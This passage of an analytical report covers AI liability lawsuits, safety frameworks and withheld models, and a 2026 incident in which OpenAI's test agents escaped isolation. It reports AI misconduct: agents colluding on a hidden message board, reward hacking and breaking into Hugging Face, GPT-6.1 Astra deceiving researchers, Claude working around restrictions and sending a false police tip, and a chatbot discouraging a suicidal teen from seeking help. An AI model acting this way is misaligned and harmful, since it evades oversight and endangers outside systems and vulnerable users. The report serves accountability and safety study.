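OpenAI can argue that it has no duty to prevent a user's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. But the Raines accuse OpenAI of making their son's condition worse, which is more serious than failing to rescue him. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found a duty on similar grounds, because the developer had created the risk by releasing the app.

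OpenAI has called Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, which is hard to believe. The company must have considered such use, because it prohibits people from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It had also written instructions for how the model should respond to suicidal users, and its staff had seen disturbing answers on the subject years before. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the court defines the harm narrowly, as safeguards that weakened over months of conversation with one user.

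**Breach and safer design.** California courts have two tests for a design defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, jurors weigh how serious and likely the danger was against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. This resembles Hand's formula, except that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

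The Raines allege that OpenAI already had most of what it needed for a safer design:

- Its moderation software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.
- ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics, so OpenAI knew how to make it decline a request.
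- OpenAI's rules told the model to assume that users had good intentions, and listed suicide under subjects needing extra care instead of under those it must refuse.

The refusal of song lyrics proves less than it seems to, because withholding lyrics harms nobody, while ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager might cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help. The software was also unreliable. By the Raines' own account, it gave a self-harm score of zero to a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of danger, but hundreds on a 16-year-old's account are much stronger evidence. OpenAI could have sent such an account to a human reviewer without shutting out everyone who mentions suicide.

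In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because that could discourage companies from making improvements. California makes an exception for strict product liability. How much the Raines' lawyers can use these controls as evidence could therefore depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, which is disputed.

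To prove causation, the Raines have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in their son's death and that he would probably have lived without it. OpenAI answers that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The dispute is hard to resolve even with complete records. Suppose a missing safeguard would have prevented 30 of 100 similar suicides (invented figures), but nobody can tell which 30. Each family can then show only a 30% chance that the safeguard would have saved their relative, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. All 100 families would lose, even though the company had contributed to 30 of the deaths.

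Saved conversations can raise those odds for a particular person. The Raines allege that Adam told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that the chatbot urged him not to leave it. If jurors believe this, they could reasonably conclude that a different answer might have led his family to intervene.

Older cases often treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation. California courts made an exception when the defendant's wrongdoing had left the person unable to control the impulse to commit suicide. The Raines can also argue that the alleged design was careless because of the risk of suicide, so a suicide cannot excuse it.

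**Terms of use.** In its answer to the lawsuit, which NBC News reported in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT for his death. It pointed out that its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid them to get around its safeguards. California jurors can reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault, so this defence may lower the damages without defeating the claim. It is weak against the family of a 16-year-old because minors can generally cancel their contracts, and a rule that a company does not enforce is a poor precaution. The terms do not help OpenAI against Suzanne Adams's estate unless she used ChatGPT herself.

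A death clearly counts as damage in a negligence claim. Some of the other coordinated plaintiffs, such as Allan Brooks, survived and are suing over psychological harm, which is harder to recover for.

### When a user hurts someone else

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the Florida State University case, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts generally treat a deliberate crime as the criminal's own responsibility, but they make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

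OpenAI can't read every conversation, but its position changes once somebody reports a dangerous user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his conversations. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on the day it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. If the case goes further, the date of the first warning could matter more than how OpenAI released the model.

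Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg as saying that the risk OpenAI knew of "may not be the same" for Soelberg's violence towards himself and towards his mother, Adams. A warning about suicide would not necessarily have alerted OpenAI to a risk of murder, so the two estates could get different results from the same conversations. Soelberg's estate also has to explain why it should collect money for his death when he had first killed Adams, who did nothing to contribute to her own death.

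### Executives and internal records

Company officers can be liable for wrongs they personally direct or take part in, but not just because of their job titles. The Raines accuse Altman of personally rushing GPT-4o's launch. He lives in California, so its courts clearly have jurisdiction over him. The founders of Character Technologies disputed Florida's jurisdiction over them, and Conway gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence on that question. Conway did not decide whether the founders were personally at fault.

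The allegation about Altman will not by itself connect the launch date with the death of the Raines' son, because the rushed week of tests concerned catastrophic risks. The Raines need evidence that OpenAI also dropped or shortened tests that would have exposed the problem with long conversations about suicide.

| What the Raines have to prove | The question about the release | Records that could answer it |
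|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Had anyone warned that GPT-4o handled suicidal users badly or made people dependent on it? | Testers' reports, staff messages, earlier complaints |
| Breach | Which tests did OpenAI drop or shorten when the date moved? | Test schedules from before and after the change |
| Safer design | Had OpenAI considered ending or escalating such conversations, and why did it decide against it? | Design proposals, cost estimates, clinicians' advice |
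| Causation | Would the safeguard have changed the answers Adam received? | His saved conversations, run again on a version with the safeguard |
| Altman's liability | Who chose the date, and what did that person know? | Messages between Altman and the safety staff |

These records could also clear OpenAI. For example, keeping the conversation open would look like a considered judgment if clinicians had advised against cutting off suicidal users, but more like neglect if nobody had asked them.

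### How the states avoid the problem of causation

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's suit, filed in November, concerns a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

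A family must connect the chatbot to one particular death, but under a typical state consumer-protection law, an attorney general has to show only that a company made claims likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A suicide is evidence that the safety claims were false, and the state need not prove that the person would otherwise have lived. In the example of the 100 families, the state could win even though every family lost.

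The states point to statements such as the age rating of 12+ or 13+ that OpenAI gave its app. They also allege that the company promised more computing power for safety research than it delivered and released one model after another without enough testing. The states can use internal documents to compare what OpenAI told the public with what its own tests had found. If staff knew that safeguards failed in long conversations while the company assured parents that the app was suitable for teenagers, that discrepancy would make up most of the states' case.

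Some claims will be easier to prove than others. An age rating is specific, but courts often dismiss a general boast such as "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk. OpenAI can point to the risks it disclosed, including emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card, though few parents read system cards. Such suits may encourage developers to say less about safety. Any penalties usually go to the state, so a family that wants compensation still has to prove causation.

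The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same arguments, much as they did in the states' cases against Meta, which settled in August 2026. The courts may well disagree with one another.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has so far only investigated chatbot companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. A second investigation began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection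 violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Like the states, the FTC can act against deceptive claims. It can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency could therefore challenge a careless release even if the developer had promised nothing about safety. It would not have to prove that the model caused any particular death, but it would have to weigh the likely injuries against the help that hundreds of millions of other people get from the chatbot.

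## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: models held back

The largest developers have safety frameworks, written policies that are supposed to stop a dangerous release before it causes harm that could lead to a lawsuit. In 2026, two of them held back major models. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had behaved badly in tests. Both companies relied on their own judgement, and Anthropic had loosened its framework weeks before limiting Mythos.

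### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer has to add certain safeguards, and if they aren't ready, it has to delay the release or stop training. Staff write the rules early so that they decide what is too dangerous before they have a finished model and a launch date to defend.

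Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of capability to sets of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. The third level deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic began applying it in May 2025, using classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says it left the fourth level and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. The company also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

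OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

| | Anthropic until February 2026 | Anthropic since February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows a crossed threshold | Required safeguards, or a pause | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do, plus stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
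| Role of competitors | The promise to pause did not wait for rivals to pause too | The strongest measures depend on the whole industry adopting them | OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

If-then rules are only as clear as the tests behind them. Suppose that a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points. The developer recruits 100 novices and gives half of them the model. Twelve of the 50 with the model succeed, and five of the 50 without it. (All these figures are invented.) The difference is 14 points, but the 95% margin of error is about as large:

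1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.14

The true effect could be anything from roughly zero to 28 points, so the trial cannot show whether the model has crossed the threshold. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many participants. Anthropic describes a similar problem with its real models. They pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

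A framework also covers only the dangers its authors choose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots. OpenAI's record supports this criticism, since GPT-4o passed its tests for catastrophic risks, none of which measured flattery.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

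On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer contained the promise. It gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness. And one company could not meet some of the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

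Competition mattered too. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful models, and the careful one will lose the money and staff it needs for safety research. This is reasonable if the company really is more careful than its rivals, but every developer can believe this about itself.

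Critics reply that a promise to pause is worth something only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. An Anthropic board member defended the new policy as more flexible than tying the company "to the mast". But Odysseus, the source of the phrase, had his sailors tie him up because he expected to change his mind and steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the bar for changing the rules should be much higher, especially when a company is responding to a pending event.

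Anthropic has replaced the promise with non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. These reports give outsiders more to check than the old promise did, but a report can reveal a danger without obliging anyone to act on it. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the August 2026 report and said in November that the report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Anthropic also changes the policy often, and lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

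### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after it dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that the model's hacking ability came from its general skill at programming, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the flaws in it. Anthropic therefore could not easily remove the ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. Defenders need the same ability to find flaws before attackers do.

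Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside partners received access at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying it formed the project "because of capabilities we've observed". Anthropic based this explanation on what it had seen the model do, rather than on a threshold in its policy.

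Some specialists suspected the announcement was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. This time, a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes "a step up over previous frontier models", clearest in simulated attacks that require many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

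*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

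The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for far more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. A security start-up claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Both save experts' time, which may be enough to make a practical difference.

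### What the head start was worth

By 2 June, around 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Palo Alto Networks, a security company and partner, said it did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks with Mythos and other leading models. These results are impressive, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. Companies often wait until a fix is ready before publicly recording a flaw, so the rise in recorded flaws that Epoch AI measured suggests that partners did repair many of those they found, though nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented.

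By Epoch AI's rough estimate, other developers would have matched Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in November 2026, about seven months after its launch, if they had kept to the trend. The date could be anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027. Withholding the model gave defenders a head start of some months, after which attackers could expect to get similar help elsewhere. The case for delay was stronger than it was for GPT-2, because defenders had a specific job to do in that time and the tool to do it.

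Anthropic chose who got access to Mythos first. All 11 outside launch partners are based in the United States, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says the programme limited Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Starting with them makes sense, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, which endangers anyone slow to update, such as a small hospital without security staff. Organisations that write their own software gained little unless they had access themselves.

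The choice also raised a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and early access to the best model is commercially useful. Their software runs much of the internet, which was a reason to include them. But a private company was still giving a security advantage to its own investors and business partners, which is a reason for a public body to set the criteria next time.

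In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations after working with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. New members had to meet its security requirements. This condition is sensible because someone could steal access from a careless member, but it probably excludes some of the organisations least able to defend themselves.

### Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos Preview, but classifiers sent high-risk requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, a more permissive version, remained limited to vetted partners. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* summarises the case made by supporters, who pointed out that more than 95% of sessions ran at full capability. They added that over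 1,000 hours of outside attacks had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one trick that defeats the safeguards on any request.

At first Anthropic did not make clear to users when it was applying some of these safeguards. Hiding a refusal makes it harder for an attacker to learn what the classifiers catch, but a programmer who unknowingly gets the weaker model's opinion may wrongly conclude that code is safe. After complaints from AI researchers, the company admitted to Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

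Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government gave no details of its concern. According to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, but one that worked only on certain requests could still exist. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

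The 18-day ban was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights, whereas no order could have recalled the published weights of Llama 2 or DeepSeek-R1. Whether the ban was justified is harder to judge. The government never published its evidence, and the Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety concerns motivated officials.

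### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the new model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, while training of its most capable models was paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

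Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether it does what people intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Gangwar's summary of the Journal's report adds that it failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. These accounts describe the kinds of failure but not how often they occurred, which matters because a model that lies once in a million tasks is very different from one that lies once in a hundred.

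A model that works alone for longer needs a lower failure rate per step. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its authority at each step (an invented figure). The chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, in a task of 20 steps, and 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, in a task of 500 steps. The improvement that made GPT-6.1 attractive could therefore have made its faults more dangerous, even if it was no worse than GPT-6 at any single step.

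OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The version number does not show whether the company trained the problem away, added safeguards or started from a different model. To judge the fix, outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests, including some that OpenAI had not used to develop the fix. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter requirements that are slowing releases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public, and safety cases, in which staff must argue from evidence that a model is safe enough. The review before staff use covers internal deployment, which can continue even when a public launch is shelved.

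After releasing a GPT-4o update in 2025 that flattered users, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. It appears to have kept that promise with GPT-6.1, at some commercial cost.

### Companies as their own judges

The two decisions are good evidence that safety testing can change what a company does. Nothing forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from paying customers, and British testers later confirmed that its abilities were a real advance. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a year when rivals were releasing models every few weeks.

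The two delays are weaker evidence for the frameworks themselves. Anthropic held back Mythos after removing its promise to pause, so either the promise was unnecessary or the company relied on judgement that it might exercise differently next time. Neither delay was very expensive, because Anthropic had a public model of the same class within nine weeks and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. A company with nothing else to sell and a rival about to launch would be a harder test. There is also a selection effect, because the public hears about models that companies held back, but when staff argue for a delay and lose, it usually finds out only through a leak or a lawsuit.

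On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urging people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do, so the signatures show distrust of Anthropic more than agreement on a remedy.

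The organisers made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is accurate, though the statement is unfair to say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, because the company announced and explained the change on its website. The first charge is the most serious. Anthropic's own share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the company cannot say that it failed to foresee them. It has to argue that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race than out of it. The evidence on lobbying is less clear. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that a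 leaked draft bill from the company was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and worried about how many state laws the draft would have overridden.

Anthropic had already defended its record in September, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported its claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Nine days after the shares began trading, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) carried the company's answer to its safety critics in general. A spokesperson said Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision.

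Both replies compare Anthropic with its competitors, but the most careful company in an industry may still not be careful enough. The argument about a race to the top has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks soon after Anthropic published its own. But rivals can follow Anthropic as easily when it weakens its commitments as when it strengthens them. After the February change, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic would not.

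## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: harm before release

A model can harm people while its developer is still testing it, even if the developer never releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Hundreds of these agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using the agents, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

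### Two months of alerts

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They got past their isolation, exchanged messages and reached the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal system, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed |
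| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They decided not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an internal system crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and closed the gaps they had found |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach |
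| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert led staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained some internal data and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to realise that its own agents were responsible, and it found out partly by luck. Staff were following up an alert on 19 July about a separate attack when they found Hugging Face login details among the files they recovered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to warn the researchers running the test.

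### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary. Most of the rest came from the research model.

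The investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within about four hours of setting up the board, they found a way to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's report describes the aim more simply as finding solutions to the tasks.

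The agents were trying to pass a test, and their attack was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because it would help the other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage joined quickly. Telling such a model the rules may therefore not be enough to stop it from breaking them.

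The six-day investigation on OpenAI's premises focused on 7 to 13 July and was not meant to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings. As Forlini points out, OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether clearer instructions might have helped.

### The decisions that mattered

A decision about public release could not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's earlier decisions about training and testing could have.

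OpenAI trained a model to keep working at a problem for a very long time, which is useful for hard tasks but can lead to worse behaviour on impossible ones. The research model was also partly trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training, so the training may have strengthened the habit that later caused the trouble.

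OpenAI also ran the agents in very large numbers. When agents share their discoveries, such as a way out, all of them can use the best one. The investigators thought the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Testing one copy of a model may therefore reveal little about what a thousand copies will do.

The agents could share discoveries because OpenAI had connected them to a common internal system that they used for ordinary software. Some connection of this kind was useful, since a test with no tools would not measure much. The hardest decision to defend is resuming testing on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents controlled part of OpenAI's network.

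OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards. Developers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, and the public is worse off if they release it without knowing how capable it is. But a monitor that only observes a model does not affect its score. OpenAI later ran the review system used in its products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

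OpenAI has since estimated that its new monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the computing it monitors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test uses $1 million worth of computing and a break-in would do $20 million of damage. Monitoring the test would cost $200,000, which is justified under Hand's formula if it lowers the chance of a break-in by at least one percentage point. After 5 July, it would have been hard to argue that the chance of a break-in was below 1%.

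The people at risk also differed from those in the chatbot cases. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, whereas a ChatGPT user gets some benefit from the product and has at least a chance to read its warnings.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. On 30 July, the company disclosed that several models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

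Anthropic considered these incidents narrow. Each involved one copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise, did not hide its actions and in some cases tried to stop. A belief that they were in a simulation does not seem to fully explain the models' behavior. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

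In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model already on sale, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A developer therefore cannot prevent this kind of harm just by taking extra care with its most powerful models.

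Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It would have helped with the tests left online by mistake, because it is also triggered when a model unexpectedly gets internet access. A false tip sent through an ordinary web form would be harder to detect, since the model may be allowed to use the web.

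### What OpenAI knew before July

The earliest warnings were general. Researchers had studied reward hacking for a decade. Anthropic had found that leading models would take harmful actions such as blackmail in invented scenarios, though critics could reply that such scenarios prove little about real work. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and it promised layers of safeguards.

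Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's April 2026 system card. That rate could still mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million responses. Anthropic advised its partners not to run the model unmonitored.

OpenAI's rules partly covered the danger. Its safety framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, so a less capable model could run inside the company without them. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which extends its risk assessment to some internal uses in which a model might get around oversight. Two days earlier, agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet without permission.

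By 5 July, OpenAI therefore had specific evidence that its agents would attack the systems around them. It acknowledged that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. This is a fair point about the messages between agents, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how important those messages were. But staff did not need hindsight to see that agents had taken over an internal system. American law also generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so one team's failure to tell another is a weak defence.

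The scale was probably harder to foresee. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "absolutely wild" and listed what had surprised her. A reasonable developer in early July could have expected an agent to break into an outside system, but perhaps not hundreds of agents dividing the work.

### Two pauses and a new set of rules

OpenAI shut down the research model and everything derived from it on 25 July. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reward hacking arises in this trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The company was also cautious because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

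It also admitted that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Under the new rules, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

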